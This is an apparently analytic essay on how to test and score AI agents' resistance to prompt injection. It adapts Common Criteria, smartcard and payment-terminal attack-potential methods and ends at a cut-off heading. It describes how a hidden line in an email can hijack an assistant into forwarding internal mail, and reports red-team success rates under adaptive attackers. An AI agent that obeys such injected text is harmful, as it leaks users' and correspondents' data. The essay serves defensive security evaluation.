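# How much attacker effort an AI agent should withstand before deployment

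## Why a security test of an agent must state its attacker

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox, a command line or a payment account. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly describes an agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* as a system that pursues a goal for its user with the help of outside tools. Browsing agents navigate the open web, coding agents work inside a programmer's files, and conversational assistants run code and connect to other companies' services. All of them read text that strangers may have written and can act on it, which is the important point for security.

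### How an email can hijack an assistant

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which a typical agent runs. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the user. It works out a next step and writes a tool call, a short text that names a tool and the settings to run it with. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop repeats. Unlike a conventional program, which keeps its different inputs in separate channels, an agent keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results in one context, separated only by text markers, and the model processes all of it as a single sequence.

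Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden line telling the assistant to collect recent internal messages and forward them to an outside address. When the assistant opens the message, the hidden line enters its context with the rest of the text. If the model treats the line as data, the user gets a summary, perhaps with a remark about an odd request, but if it treats the line as an instruction, it next uses its tools to search for the internal messages and send them.

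This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the agent supplies the hostile text. The attacker in the example needed only an email address, not a password or access to the user's computer. A web page would also have worked. Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's published report on how it tested the model) that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

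*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports a growing view that developers can contain this weakness but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. Testers therefore tend to ask how hard it is to attack an agent successfully, which depends on the attacker.

### What "it resisted our attacks" leaves open

*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, bases its headline on the finding that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. The figure is accurate. According to Anthropic's system card, the attackers were professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, and they had ten attempts per scenario against the model with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. With those safeguards off and the model's extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In a separate test on coding tasks, an automated attacker with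 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without safeguards and 4 of 40 with one layer of them. These results do not contradict one another, because they come from different combinations of attacker and set-up. A reader who sees only the zero cannot tell which attacker it refers to.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows this more cleanly, because it kept the scenarios the same and changed the attacker. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent working on a user's task encounters an injected instruction to make an unrelated tool call. Teams of attacking agents, run on one AI model after another, searched for wording that would work. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models with 150 tries per scenario never got the model Gemini 4 Argon to make the unwanted call. Gemini 4 Argon,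 attacking a copy of itself, succeeded in 13% of scenarios with 150 tries and in 34% with its full budget of 320. A developer who had run only the weaker attackers could have reported in good faith that the model resisted every attack.

The unwanted calls in that experiment were mostly harmless in themselves, and the researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. The 34% is therefore a poor guide to how often a finished product would fail, but much better evidence of how far a result can shift when only the attacker changes.

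### Fixed suites and adaptive attackers

Test attackers differ most basically in whether they can learn from failure. A fixed suite is a set of attacks that testers write before the test and do not change in response to the agent. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that revises its attacks after seeing how the agent responds.

Fixed suites are useful for comparing defences. *AgentSecBench* (2026), for example, applies every defence to the same task with the same planted target, because a comparison means little if one defence faced a stronger attack than another. Keeping the test constant also helps in checking whether a new version of an agent is worse than the last. But *AgentSecBench* does not cover adaptive attackers, who can write a second email if the first fails, and they are the ones that matter once an agent is deployed.

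How often attacks on an agent succeed can depend heavily on who is attacking. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on a Claude model from October 2024. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the benchmark's tasks and measuring them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that stopped most fixed-template attacks failed in up to half of cases once the attacker could adapt, although that comparison used small sets of cases already known to be vulnerable. Anthropic's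 system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

Some tests fall between the two. One benchmark in the same system card replays 1,130 attacks from a public competition, in which human participants adapted to the frontier models they were attacking. But the attacks do not change when a tester replays them against a new model, so for that model they are a fixed suite.

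### What an attacker spends

"Adaptive" is still a loose description, since it covers both a teenager with a free afternoon and a funded team with its own attacking model. These attackers differ in attacker effort, meaning the resources an attacker uses to succeed. Attacker effort has six components.

Working time is the hours people spend studying the agent, writing attacks and running them. Skill is what those people, or the programs working for them, can do with the time and tries they have. The gap Kurakin and colleagues found at 150 tries was a gap in skill, because every attacker had the same allowance.

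Attackers differ in how much they know about the target. Some know only that an agent will read the page. Others know the user's task, can see the agent's replies and tool calls after each try, or know which defences they face. The best-informed attackers have the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes of wording affect it most. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 9 assumed some inside access of this kind and 28 did not. Smaller advantages can also help an attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash read the private reasoning of the copy of itself it was attacking, the share of scenarios that the target resisted fell from 73% to 61%.

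An attempt is one run of the agent with one injected text placed where the agent will encounter it. More attempts help even an attacker who reuses the same text, because a model's output varies from run to run. When CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. Compute is the processing power an attacker uses, either to train an attacking model beforehand or to run it during the attack. Researchers often measure it in GPU-hours, or hours of running one graphics processor.

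The last component, opportunity, covers whether the attacker can get text in front of the agent, how often, and how many attempts can fail before somebody notices. Test attackers usually have more opportunity than real ones. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker typically does not know the target deployment and runs a greater risk of detection with every repeat. Damianakis and Psounis describe their test attacker in similar terms, and add that their figures neither estimate real-world risk nor set an upper limit on what other kinds of attacker could do. But when a product is on general sale, anyone who can open an account can practise on their own copy of the agent, where a failed attempt alerts no victim, and then use the refined attack on somebody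 else's inbox. How much this helps depends on whether the developer monitors accounts for such practice.

Product certification combines components much like these into a single points score, called attack potential. A common scale is tempting because attackers can trade one component for another, as Damianakis and Psounis showed when they ran several automated attackers on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Their target was an open model, Qwen3.6-35B. One attacker had been trained beforehand on a related benchmark and against other models, which they estimate took at least about 78 GPU-hours. It broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt. An attacker with no training, which worked through a long catalogue of injection techniques and reworked the failures, broke 42.9% but needed up to 529 attempts per scenario.

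The two attackers get nearly the same result, but the first does its work in advance and the second does it at the target. A rule that locks out a sender after ten failures would therefore severely limit the second attacker but not affect the first one's opening attempt. A tester who allows ten attempts and brings no trained attacker has left out both routes, and may mistake the resulting low attack success rate for robustness.

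Attack success also doesn't rise at a fixed rate with effort. A second untrained attacker in the same study, which kept rewriting one strong opening text instead of using the catalogue, broke 68.2% of scenarios with up to 601 attempts each. It was allowed only slightly more attempts than the first, and its large gain came from using them differently. Kurakin and colleagues found that the benefit of stored experience also varied, depending on the attacker. A library of strategies from earlier attacks cut the target's resistance from 91% to 73% against a mid-range attacker model, but only from 35% to 34% against the strongest one, which apparently had little need for it.

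### Two ways to count successes

Even with the attacker fully described, the same test data can give two quite different success rates. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose a test makes 100 attempts at each of 10 scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%, however the successes are distributed. The scenario-level rate is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, if all 20 successes are in the same scenario, but 100% if each scenario has two.

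Which of these two agents is safer depends on the attacker. Attacks on the first agent succeed about one time in five in its one weak scenario, so an attacker there needs around five attempts on average. No attack succeeded in the other nine scenarios. The second agent takes around fifty attempts to break in any scenario, but a patient attacker can succeed in all of them. The first agent is the easier target for an attacker who has only a few attempts and knows which scenario is weak. With unlimited attempts and one particular goal, an attacker would do better to target the second.

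In real results, too, two tests can have nearly the same success rate per attempt but very different rates per scenario. Without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, Claude Opus 5 gave in to 0.56% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test and 0.54% in its computer-use test. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios (about 33%) and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios (about 7%). Both tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and that number must be reported with the scenario-level rates because further attempts can only raise them.

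### How much is enough, and who decides

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a defence should be judged by how it holds up against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial restriction on compute. Every actual test has to stop, though, because the money runs out or the release date arrives, and an agent that nobody has broken in 300 attempts may still be broken on the next one. A developer who releases an agent has therefore accepted some finite level of attacker effort as sufficient, whether or not anyone wrote it down. That level is the required effort, meaning the attacker effort an agent must withstand before its developer releases it.

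No test can be unlimited, so someone must set a finite amount of attacker effort that an agent should have to withstand. It is not obvious what that amount should be or who should have the authority to set it. The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a shared responsibility. Developers train the model and work on its resistance to prompt injection. Deployers, the companies that serve an agent to users, can confine it, restrict its access and monitor what it does. Users choose which permissions to grant, and broader permissions allow more damage. But the developer pays for the testing and for any delay, while much of the loss from a hijacked mailbox falls on the user, and some of it on correspondents who never agreed to let an agent read their messages.

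## How product certification scores attacker effort, and how the score fits agents

Makers of smartcards and payment terminals face the same problem as agent developers, because an attacker with enough time and money can break almost any product. Certification schemes therefore set an amount of attacker effort in advance and fail the product if an attack that takes less effort succeeds. The best-known scheme is the Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories evaluate IT products and certification bodies issue certificates. The laboratories follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), or CEM. The standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022 has the same content, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide to the current edition by the security company atsec. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*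 (2025), the final draft of the next edition, went to a vote that closed in February 2026.

### Five factors, added up

Under the CEM, an evaluator scores each attack rather than the whole product. The score, called attack potential, is the sum of the points for five factors.

Elapsed time runs from when the attacker first suspects a weakness to when they carry out the attack. Expertise is general skill with the type of product and the ways of attacking it. Knowledge of the product is information about the specific product under attack. It is public if anyone can find it, restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if it stays within particular teams, and critical if only a few individuals have it.

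Window of opportunity is the access an attack needs, which matters because longer access makes detection more likely. Easy access means less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product. Moderate access means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and access beyond either limit is difficult. Equipment is standard if the attacker can readily download or buy it, specialised if getting it takes some effort, and bespoke if somebody has to make it specially or the supplier restricts who can have it.

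| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; too short for the attack: not exploitable |
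| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Common Criteria describes these values as "not mathematically proven" and offers them as guidance. Evaluators may choose a value between two steps, and the authority overseeing an evaluation may require a different table. The method therefore doesn't prevent anyone from drawing up a table for agents.

An attacker's motivation affects how high a score the product should have to reach, because a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and better equipment. It doesn't change how many points a given attack receives.

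### From a score to a pass mark

A product's certificate refers to one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The score of a successful attack determines which levels the product can still meet.

| Score of the successful attack | Band of the attack | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
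| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

The band names are easy to misread, because they describe the attack. A product that falls to a Moderate attack resists only Enhanced-Basic attackers. If T, E, K, W and Q stand for the points for time, expertise, knowledge, window and equipment, a product passes a level when every successful attack satisfies

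T + E + K + W + Q ≥ θ

The threshold θ is 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. A product fails if even one successful attack scores below the threshold, no matter how many higher-scoring attacks it withstands. In Common Criteria's own example, a product whose developer aimed for AVA_VAN.5 fails because an attack worth 21 points succeeds, which means the product resists only Moderate attackers. Evaluators must also check combinations of weaknesses, since one may make another easier to exploit, and exploiting both may score lower than exploiting either alone.

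The levels also differ in how thoroughly the laboratory searches for weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses. From AVA_VAN.3, that search should extend to conference papers and university theses, and at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 the evaluator works through all the design documents according to a plan. A pass at a low level is therefore weaker evidence, because the laboratory assumed a weaker attacker and searched less thoroughly.

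Whoever writes a product's security requirements can choose the level by listing the attacks that must not succeed, scoring each one with the table and taking the highest score. If that score falls in the Moderate band, the product has to meet AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. An agent developer could set a required effort in the same way, even with a different points table.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

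The CEM gives an attack one score, but smartcard evaluators give it two because card issuers care a great deal whether an attack stays difficult after someone publishes instructions for it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published their scoring tables in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The European Commission had not yet formally adopted the document when it came out, but *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from the industry standards body GlobalPlatform, shows the same score bands in use in May 2026.

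The identification score covers the work of finding an attack and demonstrating it on the product. The exploitation score covers the work of repeating the attack on another copy. Evaluators assume that a different person repeats it, using step-by-step instructions from whoever found it. In the table below, the number before each slash is for identification and the number after it is for exploitation.

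| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
| Samples of the product | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
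| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |

Evaluators add the two scores. A product counts as resistant to Basic attackers only if every successful attack on it totals at least 16 points. The minimum is 21 for Enhanced-Basic attackers, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High.

Thiebeauld (2015) rated an attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis of many measurements. Finding the attack takes less than a month (3 points), an expert (5), critical knowledge of the chip (6) and specialised equipment (3), for a total of 17 points. Repeating it takes less than a day (3), a proficient person (2) and the same kind of equipment (4), but no inside knowledge, for a total of 9. The combined 26 points put the chip in the Moderate range, although an attacker who already has the instructions needs only the effort scored at 9.

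Some of the smartcard rules for repeated attacks are directly relevant to agents. Evaluators give no exploitation points if the finder has extracted a master key that every card shares, because the instructions can include the key. The time and expertise needed to invent a new type of attack count only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as available to everyone. ENISA acknowledges that assuming full sharing is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable attack to themselves.

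When the two scores are added, an attack that is hard to discover can get a high total even if it is trivial to repeat. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), version 6.1 of the rules for payment terminals, addresses this by setting one minimum for an attack's total score and another for its exploitation score alone.

| What the attacker tampers with or obtains | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
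|---|---|---|
| Secret keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Keypad for entering PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Chip card reader | 20 | 10 |
| On-screen prompts | 18 | 9 |
| Account data from a magnetic stripe or contactless card | 16 | 8 |

An attack that scored 17 for finding and 9 for repeating would reach the keypad's total of 26, but the keypad would still fail because 9 is below the minimum of 13 for repeating. PCI uses its own scoring tables, so its totals can't be compared with ENISA's. The minimums rise with what the attacker stands to gain. The PCI Security Standards Council set its requirements by weighing the reduction in risk against the cost of designing and making the devices, and it reviews the scores periodically as attack techniques improve. The figures above are from version 6.1. *Just Published* (Malone, 2025) announced version 7.0, which contains 59 changed requirements.

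### What the factors become for an agent

Elapsed time is the hardest factor to carry over to agents. A month spent attacking a smartcard is largely a month of someone's work at a bench. Someone attacking an agent may spend an hour writing a program and leave it running over the weekend, or run a thousand copies and make the same number of attempts in minutes. Calendar time measures neither the human attention an attack takes nor the amount of automated searching, so a rating for an agent needs to record person-hours for the first and machine-hours for the second.

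Expertise carries over to agents more easily. For smartcards, a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings, while an expert can devise a new attack or adapt an old one to new defences. For agents, a layman would paste in a published text, a proficient attacker would run a public attack program with changed settings, and an expert would defeat a defence that nobody has broken before. The "multiple experts" level would apply only if the attack needed expertise in separate fields, such as attacking language models and using the accounting software that the agent operates.

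For an agent, knowledge of the product includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the names and settings of the tools, the rules about which actions need approval, and the model's internal parameters. In the smartcard scheme, the rating depends on how well the developer protects this information. A system prompt that the agent recites when asked would therefore count as public, even if the developer has marked it confidential. The parameters of a downloadable model are also public. Those of a closed model might count as critical, which would add 11 points to the CEM score for the same attack.

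For an agent, the window of opportunity is the number of attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices and responds. It is usually unlimited for a public agent, since an attacker can open an account and practise there. An attacker who can reach an agent only through one company's inbox has far fewer attempts, and each attempt leaves an email behind.

For attacks on agents, equipment means compute and attack software. ENISA rates equipment mainly by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. It lists a high-end graphics card as standard. Attackers can rent compute by the hour, so these price bands probably overstate how much equipment limits them. Damianakis and Psounis estimated at least 78 GPU-hours for training their attacker, or a little over three days on a single card. If that card counts as standard, the training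 adds 1 point for time under the CEM and none for equipment.

Smartcard evaluators also have a rule for tests that give the tester special help. A laboratory may attack an "open sample", a version of the product with some protections removed, and then estimate how much effort the attack would take without it. The evaluator scores the attack with and without the sample and normally takes the lower score. The score with the sample includes an extra 0, 2, 5 or 9 points, depending on how closely the developer guards such samples. If a similar product with weaker protections is already on sale, the evaluator adds fewer points, because an attacker could practise on that product instead.

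Agent developers often test in a similar way, with safeguards off or with the model's private reasoning visible to the attacker. The smartcard rule suggests how to score attacks found this way. If outsiders can reach the same model without the safeguards, for instance through an API, the tester had little advantage and the attack deserves few extra points. But if nobody outside the company could get the same help, the evaluator has to estimate how much harder the attack would be without it.

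### A published text on a public browsing agent

Suppose a researcher publishes an injection text that makes a popular browsing agent copy details from a user's account into a form. Someone with no security training finds the text, tests it on a free account and pastes it into a web page. This takes an afternoon, which scores 0 points for time under the CEM. The attacker is a layman (0) using public information (0), with unlimited access to the agent (0) and an ordinary computer (0).

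The total is 0. If the text works, the agent fails every level from AVA_VAN.1 upwards.

The smartcard tables also count the researcher's earlier work. Suppose an expert took two weeks and 50 attempts on a private account to find the text, using public information and an ordinary computer. If each attempt counts as a sample, finding the attack scores 11 points, with 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 0 for public information, 2 for the attempts and 1 for the computer. Repeating the attack takes less than an hour and a few attempts, so it scores only 2 points, for the computer. The total of 13 is too low for any rating. Once the certification body stops counting the time and expertise needed to find the attack, the total falls to 5.

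A fixed suite of known attacks consists largely of texts like this one. An agent that resists the whole suite has resisted attacks that score close to 0, which is about what the public search at AVA_VAN.1 would cover. That result is useful, but it isn't evidence that the agent would resist an attack that scores even a few points.

### A targeted attack on one company's agent

Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads emails from suppliers, searches contract files and replies to routine questions. A supplier wants a competitor's prices. The agent runs on a commercial model behind a filter for injected instructions, and suppliers can reach it only by email.

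In one version of the attack, an expert spends three weeks building a replica of the agent and writing messages that get past the filter. The expert learns the tool names and approval rules from a contractor who installed the agent under a non-disclosure agreement. The attack needs about forty emails over two weeks and a substantial set of custom attack scripts, which the CEM counts as specialised equipment.

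In a version that takes less effort, a proficient attacker downloads a free attack program and gets a working message within a week. The attacker doesn't need the contractor, because the agent lists its tools when a supplier asks what it can do.

| Factor | Expert's attack | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 4 | Under a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
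| Knowledge of the agent | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |

The agent can still meet AVA_VAN.4 if the expert's attack is the lowest-effort one that succeeds, but it fails every level if the easier attack also works. The company's defences are the same in both cases, and an evaluator who had not thought to ask the agent about its tools, or had not heard of the free program, would have reported the higher score in good faith. The rating is therefore only as reliable as the evaluator's search for low-effort attacks. This is also true of smartcards, but their evaluators work from an agreed catalogue of attack methods, which they must at least consider for every product.

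The smartcard tables give a lower result even for the expert's attack. Finding it scores 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for restricted knowledge, 2 for forty attempts and 3 for equipment, or 15 in all. If the finished message then works within ten tries on a colleague's copy of the same agent, a second person can repeat the attack in less than an hour from an ordinary computer, which adds 2 points. The total of 17 rates the agent as resistant to Basic attackers only, whereas the CEM's 21 rated it as resistant to Moderate ones. Much of the difference arises because the smartcard tables score repeating an attack separately, and a large share of the available points goes only to attacks that stay hard to repeat.

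### Attacks that work only some of the time

The same text may succeed against an agent in only one attempt out of fifty, but both ratings were made as if an attack either works or does not. Under the CEM, evaluators classify attacks as successful or unsuccessful. Its basic model excludes "unlikely chance occurrences", though an evaluator may cite them to justify a different rating.

Certification deals with randomness more than this suggests. In one Common Criteria example, an attacker guesses a four-digit pass number with no repeated digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, and the system rejects 14 simple sequences, which leaves 5,026. On average the attacker needs half that many guesses, or 2,513. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so the average attack takes about 42 hours, which scores 1 under Common Criteria.

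The same conversion works for an agent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the attacker can make r attempts an hour, the average time to a first success is 1 ÷ (p × r) hours. An injection that succeeds once in 2,500 attempts, at 60 attempts an hour, also takes about 42 hours and scores 1 point for time. If the mail system lets through only ten messages a day from any one sender, the same injection takes 250 days on average and scores 19. An attacker with a hundred sender addresses can reduce that to two and a half days and 1 point. In this example, the score depends mostly on the limit on attempts and how easily an attacker can get round it, rather than on the model's resistance.

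Smartcard evaluators have a more direct way to score unreliable attacks. They give points for the number of cards an attacker must use up, and one reason they list for needing many is that an attack succeeds "only with some probability". For a product with 20,000 copies, they consider an attack impractical if finding it takes more than 1,025 samples or repeating it takes more than 248. These points make sense for cards, because each card costs money and a failed attack may destroy it. But an attempt on a public agent costs almost nothing and leaves the agent intact, so adding 4 or 6 points for a hundred attempts would make the agent look safer than it is. The points are easier to defend where each attempt might expose the attacker, as in the purchasing example.

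Evaluators still have to decide what rate counts as success. ENISA notes that a fault an attacker can induce only once in 10 or 100 attempts may still be useful, depending on how people use the card. Similarly, an attack on an agent that works 1% of the time may be useless to someone with a single chance to hijack an executive's assistant, but it is enough for someone whose web page ten thousand agents will read. An agent's score therefore means little without the success rate and the number of attempts behind it.

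### Free copies, cheaper skill and interchangeable points

An injection text takes no effort to copy. In this respect it resembles the shared master key, for which smartcard evaluators give no exploitation points. Suppose attackers find a text using only public information and an ordinary computer. Under the tables, finding it would score at most 6 + 7 + 0 + 3 + 1 = 17, even if several experts needed more than four months and over a hundred attempts. Repeating the attack from an ordinary computer adds 2. The total of 19 is still in the Basic range, so no amount of time or skill spent finding the text could earn the agent a better rating.

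That may be too harsh when texts don't transfer well. A message written for one company's agent may fail on another with different tools and instructions, and repeating the attack then takes further work, which should earn points. A minimum score for exploitation, like PCI's, would fail any agent that a stranger could attack in every deployment by reusing one text, but would give credit to an agent that forced attackers to start again for each target. Developers would have to test more than one deployment to find out whether successful texts transfer.

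The points for expertise are also likely to become outdated. Common Criteria already accounts for people with little skill using tools that experts have built and given away, and AI speeds this up. Attackers use AI to compare patched and unpatched software within minutes, according to the abstract of *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference. Before giving an attack 6 points for needing an expert, an evaluator should check whether a public program can now do the expert's part.

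Adding the points together creates another difficulty, because attacks that need different defences can get the same score. Under the CEM, a layman who needs three months scores 10, and so does an expert who needs one day and specialised equipment (6 for expertise and 4 for equipment). Both attacks are rated Enhanced-Basic. Changing the agent's filter every week might undo the layman's progress, but the expert would finish before the first change.

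The points are not logarithms of effort. Going from one day to one week, a sevenfold increase, adds 1 point, while doubling from one month to two adds 3. Adding them is therefore harder to justify than adding logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the underlying effort. The scale is also coarsest where attacks on agents are likely to fall, because everything up to a week scores 0 or 1. The smartcard table suits agents better in this respect because it separates an hour from a day and a day from a week.

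The total can also give too much credit to a fragile defence. A developer who keeps tool names secret may gain 3 or 7 points, as many as from forcing the attacker to spend several more weeks, but may lose them all when one employee posts a screenshot. The five separate values are therefore more useful to a buyer than their sum, because they show which protection would be lost if circumstances changed.

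### Attempts to score attacks on AI systems

No certification scheme appears to have published an attack-potential table for AI agents as of December 2026, though researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal, knowledge and cost, among other criteria, but does not turn these criteria into a points score. It also argues that a reasonable attacker will avoid the AI system if another route to the same goal is cheaper. For the purchasing agent, that route might be bribing an employee, in which case further hardening of the model would do little to protect the prices.

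*Graph of Effort* (2025) scores the effort of attackers who use AI against ordinary software. For each stage of an attack, the scorer checks whether a ready-made AI tool exists and, if not, whether the attacker could readily get the data to train one. The method avoids ratings such as low, medium and high because people disagree about what counts as expertise. The same objection applies to the CEM's levels of layman, proficient and expert. A rating for agents could avoid the problem in a similar way, by being based on whether a public program can carry out each step.

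European standards bodies are drafting *prEN 18282*, a standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to its summary, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a security measure achieves its goal, but the summary does not mention attack potential.

The certification community is discussing how well the score fits AI. ICCC's *Everything AI and Common Criteria*, a panel description, says that current evaluation methods may not fully capture the security of AI systems. ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, another panel, lists the calculation of attack potential among the practices that AI is reshaping. One talk on the ICCC programme objects more strongly that Common Criteria assumes a product always gives the same output for the same input, which language models do not. The speakers direct this objection mainly at the parts of an evaluation that cover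 design documents and functional tests. It applies less to attack potential, where evaluators already score guessing attacks and unreliable faults. For immediate use, the speakers propose a route to certification at EAL 2, the second-lowest of the scheme's seven assurance packages. In the long term, they propose add-on requirements that set limits on a model's variable outputs.

The closest attempt to a score for agents is another talk on the programme for the ICCC in Rome in September and October 2026. The speaker planned to present metrics for the attacker potential needed for particular attacks on deep learning models, including language models and agents, and to match the level of assurance to the attacks a product must withstand. Testing the metrics on a model product was still a possible future project.

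## Time-boxed tests and what a clean result proves

A developer can set the tester's effort in advance instead of scoring the attacker's. In a time-boxed test, the organisers of a security test decide its length or staffing before it starts. If no attack succeeds before the time is up, the test has a clean result. Certification bodies, bank supervisors and laboratories that test safes all use time-boxed tests, though they choose the length for different reasons. How much a clean result proves is a statistical question, and the answer is less than most people would guess.

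### Person-days for IT products

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, introduced the first fixed-time certificate for IT products, the CSPN (first-level security certification). The agency's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) gives a laboratory 25 person-days of work within eight calendar weeks, plus 10 person-days if important security functions rely on cryptography. The laboratory can propose a different total, for instance because a product takes a lot of work to install, but the total must stay between 15 and 60 person-days.

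BSI, the German agency, followed in 2021 with a similar certificate, the BSZ. ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022) gives a range of 15 to 60 person-days for both schemes, and each agency recognises most of the other's certificates. Both schemes follow the European standard EN 17640, CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), which lets each scheme set the number of days for each task. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026), lists an amended version that took effect there in July 2026.

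ANSSI says it limits the time because of cost and delay. BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)* likewise stresses that manufacturers can plan around the evaluation. Both agencies also want the budget to match the strength of the expected attacker, but they set it for each product according to its complexity and range of features. These aims can conflict, because a product with twice as many functions needs roughly twice the testing for the same coverage, even if its attackers are no stronger. Spending 25 days on a simple device therefore doesn't represent the same attacker effort as spending 25 days on a complicated one.

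During a CSPN evaluation, the applicant may not update the product, and the laboratory contacts the applicant only if it needs something. If the work overruns, ANSSI can close the project, and the applicant may still owe the laboratory its fee. ANSSI also turns away products with too many functions to examine in the time available, and suggests certifying them in stages. ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) allows an evaluator to fail a product because its list of known vulnerabilities is too long to analyse before the deadline. A shortage of time therefore often counts against the product, whereas in a test without such rules it makes an agent look more secure, because the parts that nobody reached produce no successful attacks.

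Each successful attack found within the time box is scored on a table almost identical to the one in the Common Criteria methodology, and the product fails if any attack scores 13 points or less. An attack that took an expert the full eight weeks, with public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer, would score 7 for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 13. Almost any attack a laboratory finds without special help is therefore enough to fail the product. Even so, ANSSI warns that a pass cannot guarantee that the product has no exploitable weakness.

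Many agents would have trouble qualifying for a CSPN. ANSSI does not certify analysis or detection functions, such as application firewalls, file filters and intrusion detection, because it has no agreed state of the art to judge them by. A filter for injected instructions would presumably be excluded too. For products that contain such components, ANSSI suggests assuming that an attacker has already compromised the components and testing whether the rest of the product still protects its sensitive data. Agent developers could likewise assume the model is already hijacked and test whether the limits on its tools hold.

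### Twelve weeks for a bank, minutes for a safe

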